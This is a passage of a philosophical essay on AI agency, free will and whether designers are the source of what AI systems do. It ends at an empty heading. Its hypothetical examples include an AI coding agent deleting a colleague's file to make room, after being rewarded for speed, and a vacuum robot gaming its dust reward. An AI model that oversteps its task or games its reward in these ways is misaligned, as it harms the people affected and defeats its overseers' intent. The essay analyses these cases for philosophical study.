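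A toy generator might multiply the seed by 5, add 3, find the remainder after dividing by 16, and express that remainder in sixteenths. A seed of 7 gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. The random number is 6/16, or 0.375, and the answer is "Yes". A seed of 2 gives 13, which makes the random number 13/16, or about 0.81, and the answer is "No". Real generators do much more arithmetic, but they also give the same number whenever they start from the same seed. If the weights, the question and the rest of the calculation are also the same, the answer will be the same.

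The model clearly fails Steward's test for a two-way power, though this application of the test is not hers. With everything earlier held fixed, including a seed of 7, the model could not have answered "No". The figure of 0.3 is roughly how often "No" would come up over many different seeds. If the system takes its seed from the computer's clock, the user might have received the other answer by pressing the key a moment later. That makes the model hard to predict, but the answer is still not up to the model.

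Now suppose an engineer replaces the generator with a detector beside a speck of radium, so that the timing of the next click supplies the number. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing earlier fixes the answer. But the answer is open only in the way the radium's emission is. At noon the model has a power to give some answer, because a question would trigger it, and in this respect it is like water. It has no power at noon to give "Yes" in particular. The timing of the click determines whether the answer is "Yes" or "No", and a one-way power combined with a chance event is not a two-way power.

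The user could have a switch that turns off the randomness, so that the system always picks the more probable answer. If openness were enough for agency, the user could turn an agent into a mere thing and back again by flipping the switch.

A source theorist shouldn't dismiss the model too quickly, because the detector supplies a number but the 0.7 comes from the model's own processing of the question. If the user had mentioned dark clouds, the probability of "Yes" might have been 0.95. O'Connor's free agents also have probabilities that depend on their reasons, so to distinguish the model from the woman on the park bench, he has to rely on his further claim that the woman as a whole causes her decision. In the model's case, we know that a line of code turns the probabilities into an answer by comparing two numbers.

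Van Lier considers whether random sampling might give a model what Edmund Husserl called "indeterminate determinability". People develop stable styles of behaviour, so their friends can often predict what they will do, but they can always depart from those styles. The model's probabilities would correspond to the style, and the random element to the departures. She leaves the question open. The comparison seems weakest as an account of agency, because a friend who acts out of character does so himself, whereas the model gives its less likely answer only when the random number happens to be high.

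### Free will at the level of goals

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks it is a mistake to look for openness in the circuits or the code. He argues that an AI system has free will if it meets three conditions, which are the same for people:

- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different things that it could do.
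- Causal control: its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

We have evidence that a system meets them when we explain it best by treating it as something that chooses. List takes this idea from Dennett's intentional stance but is more of a realist about it than Dennett is. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but her ability doesn't consist in having the licence. Likewise, if we can't explain a system well without mentioning its goals, that is evidence that it really has them.

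List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about. He cites research by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found parts of language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened. To the objection that a model only predicts text, List replies that accurate beliefs may be useful for predicting text, so a model could have acquired them in training, a point he takes from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Whether it did is largely an empirical question. According to Facal's report on the May 2026 symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi maintains that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, because they only reproduce patterns in language, and that behaving like an agent is no evidence of being one.

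List's treatment of alternative possibilities is the most original part of his case. The same system can be deterministic at the level of its circuits and indeterministic at the level of its goals. Suppose the AI agent wants the faulty program to run and believes that the fault is in one of two files. Many states of its chips fit this description, and some lead it to open the first file while others lead it to open the second. Given only its goals and beliefs, it could open either, even though the exact state of its chips allows only one.

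List thinks the level of goals is the right one because explanations of choices assume that there are options. A political scientist who explains why somebody voted for a party assumes that the voter could have chosen another, compared the parties in some way, and picked one as a result. An engineer who explains in this style why a self-driving car went through a junction instead of stopping makes the same assumptions about the car.

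Causal control requires that the system would not have done what it did without the goal or belief in question, and that it would still have done it in similar circumstances with that goal or belief. Suppose a travel agent's AI system books a train because its goal is to spend as little as possible. It has control if it would have booked a flight if its goal had been to arrive early, and would still have booked the train if the user had worded the request a little differently. A system whose answers change with the wording would do badly on the second requirement.

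The same requirements show why sampling does not help even on List's account. At the level of goals, the model that advised taking an umbrella could have answered "Yes" or "No". But if the random number made the difference between the two answers, no goal or belief did, so the model lacked causal control over which it gave.

List also wants to exclude thermostats and chess computers, so he attributes free will only where an explanation in terms of choice is clearly better than one without it. One can describe a chess computer as choosing the best of many moves, but one can explain its play just as well by saying that it follows a fixed rule from each position to the next. An AI system may qualify if it is so complex that nobody can explain it except in terms of choice.

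This seems to make free will depend on how good we are at explaining things. If researchers learned to predict an AI system directly from its weights, it would apparently lose its free will. List can say that their discovery would change only our evidence about the system. But he would then need to say what it is evidence of, in a way that distinguishes a very complicated chess computer from something that chooses. His three conditions don't draw that distinction by themselves, since a chess computer has a goal and several legal moves, and a different goal would lead it to a different move.

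A strict source theorist has a more basic objection. Steward requires that the agent could have acted otherwise with everything earlier held fixed, including the state of the chips. That afternoon, the chips were in a state that led the agent to open the first file. We can say it could have opened the second only if we leave the chips out of our description. A tossed coin could land either way in the same sense, because the description "somebody tossed it at about head height" fits both heads and tails.

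List would answer that a coin has no goals, and that he requires agency and control as well as openness. He could also say that agents exist only at the higher level, so what an agent can do depends on the possibilities at that level. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that his standard is so low that coins can meet it. But it doesn't satisfy the strict theorist, who wanted the agent to settle something that the past had left unsettled. Many compatibilists never wanted that, and will wonder whether they need alternative possibilities at all. List includes them because he thinks ordinary people regard a free choice as a fork in the road.

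List's reply about prompting is more persuasive. Many AI systems do nothing until somebody instructs them, and he compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He claims only that a system may have free will while it is choosing. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coast for a long time and responds to threats that nobody foresaw. It would be odd to attribute everything the drone does months later to the person who switched it on.

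List doesn't claim that any existing system has free will, but he notes that Frank Martela argued in 2025 that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". List dislikes the phrase because it suggests a lesser kind of freedom. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, and there is no better kind that people have and machines lack.

### Conditions and degrees

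Much recent work assesses AI systems on several dimensions or capacities instead of giving a single verdict on whether they are agents. Leonard Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives each system an "agency profile" with five dimensions: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it acts for reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, complexity of goals, and generality of abilities. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including representing one's surroundings, assigning expected values to possible actions, and learning from the difference between expected and actual outcomes.

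These profiles describe differences that a yes-or-no answer would leave out. The same language model can affect the world far more directly when a framework carries out its commands than when it only answers a question. A program that plays one game very well may pursue its goal as persistently as any AI agent, but it can do nothing else. A sponge larva, one of Chai and Railton's examples, swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, but it cannot plan.

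None of these profiles measures whether a system is an ultimate source, even though they include *autonomy*. Chai and Railton use the term to mean that a system can exercise its other capacities without outside control or intervention. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly use it to mean that a system can decide on and carry out a series of actions without step-by-step guidance. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) gives a similar reading of Dung's term. A system could be fully autonomous in this sense even if the past had fixed everything it did.

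A high score on such a profile therefore supports at most the moderate version of the source view. An AI agent that changes its plan when a repair fails is responding to its situation, unlike the clock, which strikes regardless. According to Chai and Railton, people still set the final goals of most current AI agents, but the agents form their own sub-goals and plans. On the moderate version, we could say that the user is the source of the plan to have the program repaired. We could also say that the AI agent is the source of the plan to test the two files separately, provided it makes sense to say that anything matters *to* the AI agent.

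Barandiaran and Almendros deny that it does, at least for language models. They apply the three conditions for minimal agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, and argue that language models meet none of them fully:

- Individuality: a language model is not the product of its own activity, and its activity does not even affect it directly.
- Normativity: it does not generate its own goals or norms.
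- Interactional asymmetry: it is not the origin and sustained source of its dealings with its environment. They say that it fails this condition only partially.

They have a clear reason to regard individuality as a problem. A bacterium that swims to sugar can keep repairing its membrane, but a language model's answers don't change the model, whether they are good or bad. An AI agent is a slightly harder case because its actions change its notes and files, which affect what it does next. But a bad note doesn't make the agent fall apart, and the computer stores useless notes as reliably as useful ones.

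Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. It has no purposes, but it can carry out tasks that have a purpose for somebody. They don't conclude that language models are unimportant or stupid. They think people who write and plan with one may form their intentions partly through it, which makes it more than a tool for carrying out intentions they already have.

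Louis Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, had applied the same three conditions and reached the opposite conclusion, that every AI system meets them. In his view, an AI system is an individual because we can distinguish it from its surroundings by its hardware or software, and because its program has to distinguish itself from what it interacts with. It is a source of its interactions because it uses computing resources, or because it has a statistically significant effect on its environment. It has norms because its designers programmed it to reduce errors or gain rewards.

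Longin's reading makes the three conditions much easier to meet than Barandiaran and colleagues intended. They had rejected definitions of a source in terms of energy or statistical influence. Longin reports that the norms must come from the system, but then counts norms that a programmer put there. He would probably not mind this objection, because he thinks a notion of agency that admits every AI system is useless for comparing them, and he recommends a scale of different kinds of agency. Still, his result shows that the three conditions can admit everything or exclude every machine, depending on how we read "its own".

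Clémence Bergerot's view lies between these two. She holds that systems trained on rewards meet the conditions to a limited degree. According to Facal's summary, Bergerot's main reservation was that designers fix such a system's goals and decide what counts as part of it. She also discussed empowerment, a measure of roughly how much control a system has over its environment. The measure doesn't take into account what that control is for.

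### Agency and moral status

People often ask whether AI systems are agents because they want to know how to treat them. This involves two issues: whether a system is a *moral agent*, which can be responsible for what it does, and whether it is a *moral patient*, which matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent.

List says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility also requires. An AI system could be in the same position. He adds that a system could have free will without being conscious, and that something could have experiences without being able to choose or control anything. His argument therefore doesn't show that switching off an AI system could wrong it.

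At the symposium, Jeff Sebo connected different kinds of agency with different moral questions. Facal reports that he distinguished three levels:

- Minimal agency is goal-directed behaviour that adapts to the environment with some autonomy.
- Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions.
- Rational agency adds the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and to revise them for reasons.

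He thinks moral status and responsibility have more to do with the intentional and rational levels than with minimal agency, which many kinds of living things have. He recommends asking which of these capacities a system has rather than whether it is "really" an agent. If he is right, a learning vacuum cleaner could be a minimal agent without our owing it anything.

Sebo and Butlin both contributed to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which argues that three levels of agency could plausibly make something a moral patient even if it were not conscious. All three go beyond the ability to learn and pursue goals. One is reflective agency, the ability to endorse one's own beliefs, desires and intentions on reflection. Anyone who thinks the ability to learn and pursue goals is enough already has a reason to give AI systems moral consideration. John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism" requires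 even less knowledge of a system's internals. He holds that we should treat something as a moral patient if it performs equivalently to beings with significant moral status.

Dung suggests that his profiles may help clarify whether and how agency can contribute to the moral status of nonhuman beings, but he calls this use speculative. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* makes agency the first of its conditions for personhood, so agency alone would not be enough.

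Barandiaran and Almendros think it matters a good deal whether we call language models agents. They argue that minds in nature developed from the evolution of agency, so people who call the models agents are assuming that they are already on the path to having minds. To know what treatment a system deserves, they say, we have to find out what it is, and society can't settle the question by convention. Since they believe a language model generates no norms of its own, their account gives us no reason to think anything could go well or badly for it.

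Being a source seems to matter more to responsibility than to being a moral patient. If Strawson's regress argument is sound, nobody deserves blame in the fullest sense, but a dog with a broken leg would still be in just as much pain. Even if something settled its own actions in Steward's sense, we would need a further reason to think we could wrong it.

Goals might supply such a reason. Suppose a user shuts the laptop while the AI agent is still repairing the program. If frustrating a being's goals is bad for it, and the repair is the AI agent's own goal, the user has done something bad to it. If the goal belongs only to the user, she has merely changed her mind about something she wanted.

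## If designers gave a system its goals, are they the source of what it does?

If the user who shut her laptop in the middle of the repair did nothing to the AI agent, that was because the goal of repairing the program was hers. She had typed the request. The company that trained the model had given it whatever else it seemed to aim at, such as checking its work. It is tempting to conclude that everything the AI agent does originates with these people. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

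1. A thing is the source of what it does only if it acts on goals of its own.
2. An artificial system has only the goals that its makers and users give it.
3. A goal that somebody gives to a thing still belongs to the giver.
4. So the makers and users are the source of what the system does, and the system is not.

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes a version of the argument from design (unrelated to the argument for God's existence) on which a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if the machine sometimes surprises her. On this view, a machine's aims are like the meaning of a road sign. The paint means "stop" only because people use it to mean that, and the machine aims at something only because people do.

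Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a researcher at McGill University, gave another version at the May 2026 symposium. According to Facal, he held that an agent must interact with its surroundings, adapt to them, and direct itself. He granted that AI agents interact and adapt, but argued that they do not direct themselves, because people assign their goals and the systems do not generate any. He also worried that calling them agents would confuse people about whom to trust and whom to hold responsible.

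The step about who owns a goal looks doubtful, because "assigned" can mean two things. A clerk who files a report because his manager told him to may not care whether anyone files it. A woman whose parents brought her up to be honest does care about honesty, and we wouldn't say her honesty belongs to her parents. A user's request resembles the manager's order, but training a model seems more like an upbringing, at least in that it changes what the model is disposed to do.

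### Why it moved now, and why it moves that way

The distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which Potter and Mitchell applied to the bacterium, comes from the American philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a deaf man has an electrician connect his doorbell to a lamp. When a visitor presses the button, the press triggers the flash and explains why it happens at that moment. The electrician's work is the structuring cause, which explains why the button makes a lamp flash instead of ringing a bell. A defender of the argument from design can say that a machine's surroundings supply the triggers and its designers supply the structure, so the machine contributes nothing.

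*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) applies the distinction to robots in this way, but also separates the reasons *why* something acts from the reasons *for which* it acts. If a man misses a lecture because he overslept, his oversleeping explains his absence, but it was not a consideration he acted on. If he sees a doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he does act on that consideration. Likewise, a low battery explains why a robot went back to its dock, but it is a further question whether the robot took the low battery to count in favour of going back. Sandis thinks this question matters if machines are going to make important decisions for people.

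*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that some machines come close. A system that learns from rewards may also build a model of its surroundings and use it to predict what would probably follow from each available action. The paper holds that we can reasonably describe such a system as acting for reasons. This helps somewhat against the argument from design, because the designer wrote a procedure for comparing options but not the result. Sandis's question is harder to answer, because a calculation that favours an option may not be the same as someone treating a consideration as a reason to choose it.

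Dretske thought that a thing's own past could supply the structure. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, they taste good, and a connection forms between that state and pecking, partly because the state usually occurs when red pellets are present. From then on the sight of a pellet triggers a peck, but the bird's own experience structured the response. In a thermostat, somebody else made the connection, so Dretske counted the peck as an action and the thermostat's switching as a mere output.

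Dretske concluded that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed artificial networks that learn. Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy for machines to meet. AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, learned to answer "panda" whenever an internal pattern that goes with pandas occurred. But in training it received the correct label after each answer, and its answers did not affect which picture came next. Butlin thinks an agent must have learned from the effects of what it did, including effects on the situations it then faced.

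The vacuum cleaner that learns from rewards can do this. Suppose it earns a reward for collecting dust and nothing for emptying its bin at the dock. Its learning rule now has to count what an action makes possible as well as the reward, so it corrects its estimates by this error:

error = reward + 0.9 × (estimated value of the best next action) − (estimated value of the action just taken)

The 0.9 makes later rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones. At first the machine gives emptying the bin a value of 0. But once the bin is empty, it can clean the hall, which it values at 5, so the error for emptying the bin is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The machine corrects a tenth of the error, as it did in the hall, which raises the value of emptying the bin to 0.45. The value keeps rising on later trips. In time the machine goes to the dock whenever its bin is full, although nobody told it to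 or rewarded it for doing so.

The designer is still a structuring cause of these trips, because she wrote the reward and the learning rule. But the results of the machine's earlier trips explain why it goes to the dock rather than, say, circling the sofa with a full bin, and an explanation that mentioned only the designer would leave that out.

It is less clear that learning deserves so much weight. Daniel Dennett objected to Dretske that evolution or design might set up the same connections just as well. Butlin mostly sets this objection aside, noting that thermostats and some plants would count as agents if learning were not required. Engineers could record what the trained vacuum cleaner does in every situation and train a second machine to copy it. The copy would go to the dock at the same moments, but Butlin accepts that it would not be an agent, because the usefulness of emptying the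 bin never shaped its learning. Anyone who thinks the source of a movement is the mechanism that now produces it will find this hard to accept.

### Professor Plum and the goddess

Incompatibilists about responsibility use a similar argument against people. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, survey its versions. The best known is Pereboom's, which tells four stories about a Professor Plum who decides to kill a certain White:

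- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he thinks the matter over, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have done so otherwise.
- **Case 2.** The neuroscientists programmed Plum in advance to reason in this way.
- **Case 3.** Plum grew up in a selfish society, which gave him the same tendencies.
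- **Case 4.** Plum came by the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, with no manipulators in it.

In all four of Pereboom's cases, Plum meets the conditions compatibilists usually set for responsibility. For example, his decision comes from a process that responds to reasons, and he approves of the desires he acts on. Yet in Case 1 he does not seem responsible for the killing. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters to responsibility, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in all four cases.

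Mele's zygote argument reaches the same conclusion in one step. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, knows its laws and its exact state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she creates a zygote (a fertilized egg) in a woman, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Many people think Ernie is not responsible for doing so. But everybody in a deterministic universe grew from a zygote whose future the past and the laws had fixed. If Diana's plans make no relevant difference, nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything.

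Compatibilists can reply that the neuroscientists in Case 1 bypassed Plum's ability to control his own thinking, which a normal upbringing does not do. This reply fails for Ernie, because he had no such ability when Diana acted. They could say instead that Plum and Ernie are not responsible because they are other people's tools. De Marco and Cyr test this with Natalie, a gentle woman who kills her neighbour after an electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight. If she is not responsible either, then the involvement of a manipulator is not what removes responsibility.

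Michael McKenna runs Pereboom's argument backwards. He starts with Case 4, where an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible. If the cases do not differ in any way that matters, that person should stay undecided about Case 1 too. McKenna also points out that real people sometimes change deeply without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts report. His reversal shows that the four cases give us reason to reach the same verdict in each, but no reason to start from one rather than another. Someone who is surer that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 than of anything about Case 4 will still side with Pereboom.

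Pereboom's side would not help its case by saying that Ernie lacks responsibility because he is not the source of what he does. Matt King argues that "source" would then have to mean something that no one in a deterministic universe could be. Compatibilists never accepted that responsibility requires being a source in that sense, so the appeal assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

### An AI agent in Plum's place

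Suppose the AI agent that repairs programs deletes a colleague's file to make room on the disk. We can tell this story in four ways too:

- While the AI agent is working, an engineer changes numbers inside the model so that it will delete the file.
- Before the work starts, engineers train the model to delete that very file in that very situation.
- Engineers train the model on ordinary repairs and reward it for speed. It becomes careless with other people's files, though nobody had this one in mind.
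- An identical program comes about with no designer, through random copying errors on a forgotten computer.

In the first story, it seems natural to say that the engineer deleted the file and used the machine to do it. In the last, there is nobody other than the machine to name as the one who deleted it. But the program does the same calculation in the last three stories, so a defender of the argument from design has to say that its history alone makes the difference. Developers are mostly in the situation the third story describes. Like Diana, they do much of their work before there is any system whose judgement they could bypass, but they lack her foresight. A company that retrains a finished model is in a position closer to that of the neuroscientists.

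Plum's innocence is interesting because he is otherwise the sort of being we hold responsible. But few people think of an AI agent that way, so they will call it blameless in all four stories, and we can't learn from their verdict how its history affects its responsibility. To isolate that effect, we would have to imagine a machine that met every other requirement for responsibility.

### Goals that a robot cannot give up

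In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a robot whose designers have given it consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on values and adopt the ones that reasons best support. They grant it all these capacities because whenever a critic names one that robots lack, a roboticist promises to build it. They argue that such a robot might still not be responsible for what it did, because of how it came to have these capacities.

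They rely on another of Mele's stories. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully for years about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Afterwards Beth works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new values when she reflects on them. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though their minds are now alike in the relevant respects. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

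Mele explains the difference through compulsion. Roughly, he counts a person's value as compelled if she cannot voluntarily do anything that would put her in a position to shed it, and she did not arrange this herself. He extends the idea to a being that a devil creates with values it cannot shed. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position. A robot may learn a great deal, and what it learns may surprise its designers, but it needs an objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning that objective is the reward function, which engineers write and the robot cannot discard. They conclude that the robot is not responsible for anything it does on the basis of that objective. They returned to the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

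They also compared robots with groups such as companies. A company acts only through its members, who keep control of what they do on its behalf, which is one reason to leave responsibility with them. But a robot can go on acting without continuous human control, so the comparison does not settle the matter, and the answer has to depend on the argument from history.

One objection is that genes and upbringing determine people's characters too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of determination matters. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he grows uncomfortable, questions what he has been doing, gives up nearly all his old commitments, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that anyone could tell this story about a robot.

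The contrast between humans and robots is less sharp than it looks. The mercenary changes because killing has come to trouble him, but he never chose to be capable of that reaction. Hakli and Mäkelä say that a value can be compelled without coming from another agent. A baby's aversion to pain would then seem to be compelled, and most adults never lose it. This is where Strawson's regress begins. The robot they imagine can adopt whatever values reasons best support, which is roughly what the mercenary did. It is also doubtful that engineers install the goal they write down, since a trained system may not adopt its reward function as its goal. None of this shows that robots could be responsible, but anyone who appeals to "the kind of determination" still has to describe a kind that applies to robots and not to babies.

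### Evolution, upbringing and training

Sebo's warning against stricter standards for AI than for humans applies to Cossette-Lefebvre's version of the argument. If a goal is self-generated only when nothing else put it there, then hunger, curiosity and a sense of fairness don't give humans self-generated goals either. Facal reports that others at the symposium mostly agreed that current AI systems pursue goals that people assign, but noted that human agency also develops through relationships and does not emerge fully formed in isolated individuals.

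A defender can answer that developers have aims and evolution does not. Stephen Kearns's argument about manipulation suggests a dilemma for this reply. Either it matters that a designer set the goals, or it matters only that something outside the system did. If only the outside origin matters, people are in the same position as machines. If the designer matters, the defender has to explain why, since Natalie's storm seems to do as much damage as Beth's brainwashers.

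Training resembles both evolution and the raising of a child. Butlin notes that natural selection and learning both preserve things because of their effects. A taste for sweet food spread because it helped animals survive, and a pattern of numbers in a network persists because it led to reward. Nobody has to understand the pattern for this to work. But developers choose what to reward, and they do so for a purpose, as parents do when they praise a child.

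Unlike a system in training, a child usually already wants things, argues back, and asks why she should share, so her parents have to defend their reasons. Parents also usually hope that a child will end up with purposes they did not choose, whereas a company usually wants a product that does what customers ask. This difference in purpose may matter to how we should judge the company, but it seems to matter less to where an action comes from. A son still ploughs the field himself even if his parents had him because they needed help on the farm.

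Berkich objects that the argument from design depends on an old picture of programming. He describes a toy car steered by a lever that followed the notches in a plastic disc, so whoever cut the disc decided the route. Lynne Rudder Baker's *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981) argued that acting requires intentions, that intentions require a first-person point of view, and that no rule-governed processing of information can produce one. Berkich thinks her argument treats every computer as a version of the toy car, with no information except what the programmer supplies. He imagines better cars, including one that uses an echo-locator and cuts notches in its own disc to get around obstacles. Another adjusts its disc according to whether it is getting closer to its destination, and a third has a disc that produces further discs. Alan Turing proposed something similar in 1950, which was to program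 a machine to resemble a child's mind and then educate it.

Berkich's real-world example is the pair of rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity*, which NASA sent to Mars. Mission control told a rover where to go, and the rover mapped the obstacles and slopes and planned a route. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine can only repeat what its programmer knew. But it doesn't answer the argument from design, which is about goals, because mission control chose the destination.

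Training can even leave a system with a goal that nobody gave it. The vacuum cleaner that learned to follow walls rather than find dust is a simple case. Its makers caused it to follow walls, but they neither assigned that goal nor had it themselves, so people did not give the system all of its goals. The machine also goes around furniture to get back to the wall, which makes it harder to defend the argument by calling wall-following a fault rather than a goal.

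### Does surprising the designer make a machine a source?

A machine does not become the source of its behaviour by surprising people, though they often take surprise as a sign that it has begun to act for itself. Suppose the vacuum cleaner, which is rewarded for each gram of dust it collects, learns to tip out its bin and collect the same dust again. One of its engineers is astonished, but another had predicted this from the reward formula. The machine is the same for both engineers, so surprise cannot be what makes it the source of the mess on the carpet. Being predictable doesn't stop anybody from being a source either, since an honest woman's friends can be certain that she will return a lost wallet, and she still returns it herself.

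Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have argued that Diana could not perfectly predict what Ernie would do, even in a deterministic universe, and that arguments like Mele's therefore fail. De Marco and Cyr test whether prediction matters by imagining a small chance, just before the decision, that the manipulated person would faint. Nobody could then have been certain of the outcome, but the person seems no more responsible than before. In a stronger version, manipulators give a kind woman called Paru a killer's values. Until the last moment, it is open whether she will kill one of her twin neighbours, kill the other, or fall unconscious. She kills one, and many people would still say that she is not responsible. This is awkward for incompatibilists too, since Paru has the openness that they say people in a deterministic world lack.

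Someone can be the source of an event without being able to predict its details. An arsonist cannot tell which house his fire will reach first, but he is still its source. A designer's surprise may nevertheless be worth investigating, because it may show that her intentions did not shape that part of the behaviour. We can test this by varying the designers' intentions and the reward separately. If the engineers had hated the idea of a machine that tips out its dust, but had written the same reward formula, it would still have tipped out its dust. If tipping out dust had stopped earning reward during learning, the machine would have stopped doing it. The behaviour therefore depends on what it achieves, as the moderate version of the source view requires. The fire fails this test because it would have burned the house even if doing so had brought it no benefit.

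### Whose act, and whose fault

Something can be the source of an act without being responsible for it, as dogs show. John Sullins, whose work the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes, argues that we can call domesticated dogs a technology, because people have bred and trained them for human ends. Yet when a guide dog does its job well, people credit the dog as well as the trainer. Suppose a guide dog refuses to step off the kerb because a car is coming. Breeders gave it a steady temperament and a trainer taught it about cars, but most people would say that the dog, not the breeders or the trainer, stopped at the kerb. They would not have to think that the dog could deserve punishment if it had failed to stop.

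The stories about Plum and Ernie assume the same distinction. Plum reasons, decides and kills, and Pereboom concludes that he is not responsible for the killing. Even if the argument succeeds, Plum is still the one who killed. Buckareff goes further and thinks that direct manipulation undermines intentional agency as well as free agency. That is plausible for the button in Case 1, and for the engineer who intervenes in the model while it is working. It is much less plausible for a goal that somebody gave a system long ago and that the system now pursues using its own ways of responding to its circumstances.

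The argument from design is therefore strongest against a system's responsibility. If ultimate responsibility in Kane's sense is what matters, a system is responsible only if it helped to form the motives it acts from. The argument also shows that a trained system is not an ultimate source if its makers' choices and its later surroundings fully account for what it does. On Steward's strict view, a system is not an agent if earlier events fixed its movements, whether those events were a designer's plans or the weather. On the moderate version, agency depends on how the system produces its behaviour now, which the origin of its goals does not settle.

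The people who made a system are not excused just because the system is a source of what it does. Someone who trains a dog to attack strangers is to blame when it bites the postman, although the dog does the biting. Patrick Todd has argued that if God created a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie would kill a man in it, God would be in no position to blame Ernie. A company that rewarded its AI agent for speed and never for care would likewise be in no position to blame the agent for the missing file. The colleague can say that the AI agent deleted her file and that the company is at fault, and still treat who should pay as a legal question.

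## Where do ordinary judgement and the law stop the chain of causes?

The colleague who lost her file could trace the loss back as far as she liked, from the AI agent's command to the user's request, the company's training runs, and the schools that taught its engineers. But people looking for someone to blame stop well before that, and so do judges deciding who has to pay. Where they stop is evidence of what they already treat as a source of events.

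### Wind and petrol

The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave an example that psychologists still use, and which Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) describe in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*. A man throws a lighted cigarette into a shrub, which catches fire. Then either the wind makes the fire worse or a second man pours petrol on it. Hart and Honoré argue that people will tend to trace the damage back past the wind to the man with the cigarette, but to stop at the man with the petrol. This could be so even if the wind and the petrol had exactly the same effect on the fire.

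Experiments broadly support them. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate how far key events in a sequence caused a bad outcome and how much blame each deserved. People rated intentional actions as more causal than unintentional actions or physical events. In *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) found that when every link in a chain was a physical event, people tended to pick the most recent one. When the earlier link was a human action, they traced the outcome back through the recent link to the person, much as Aristotle traced movement back past the stick to the man.

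McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments using chains of causes that ended in disasters such as forest fires. Participants judged voluntary actions to be better explanations than physical causes. Their beliefs about how far society could control each kind of cause predicted this preference. Fines and warnings may stop people from dropping cigarettes, for example, but society has no similar way to control the wind. The experiments also tested whether people prefer voluntary actions because these make the outcome more probable, but measures of how much each cause changed the probability mostly failed to predict the preference.

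The second experiment by Hilton and colleagues gives some support to a different explanation. People's choice of cause was linked more closely to whether they thought a cause was enough to bring about the outcome than to whether they thought the cause and the outcome tended to occur together. But judgements about whether a cause was enough accounted for only part of the preference for human actions.

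### A hired attacker

People don't always stop at the last free action in a chain when they assign responsibility. They can also hold responsible the person who instructed someone else to act. Cheung and colleagues tested this with a story loosely based on an English court case, in which Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica and she dies of her injuries. Ninety British participants rated both men on scales from 0 to 100. When they could give each man any rating, causal responsibility averaged 89.9 for Ben and 75.0 for Adam, and blame averaged 91.0 for Ben and 83.4 for Adam. The effect size, *d*, was 0.56 for causal responsibility and 0.40 for blame. It is the average gap between the two men's ratings divided by how much that gap varied from person to person, and psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect.

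In a second experiment, with 99 participants, some people read that Veronica survived with a damaged leg and later fell down the stairs because of it. Both men then seemed slightly less responsible for her death, though their average ratings stayed above 75. The third experiment, with 136 participants, varied what each man intended. When Adam had wanted Ben only to rough Veronica up, his average rating for causal responsibility was 80.3 and Ben's was 95.4. When Adam had wanted her dead, the averages were 88.9 and 91.8, a gap that may be due to chance. Whether Ben meant to kill her made no detectable difference to how people compared the two men.

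These participants treated stopping at a cause as a matter of degree rather than looking for a single source. They judged that Ben's action somewhat reduced Adam's responsibility without removing it, and the size of the reduction depended on whether Adam had wanted the death.

### An AI system in Ben's place

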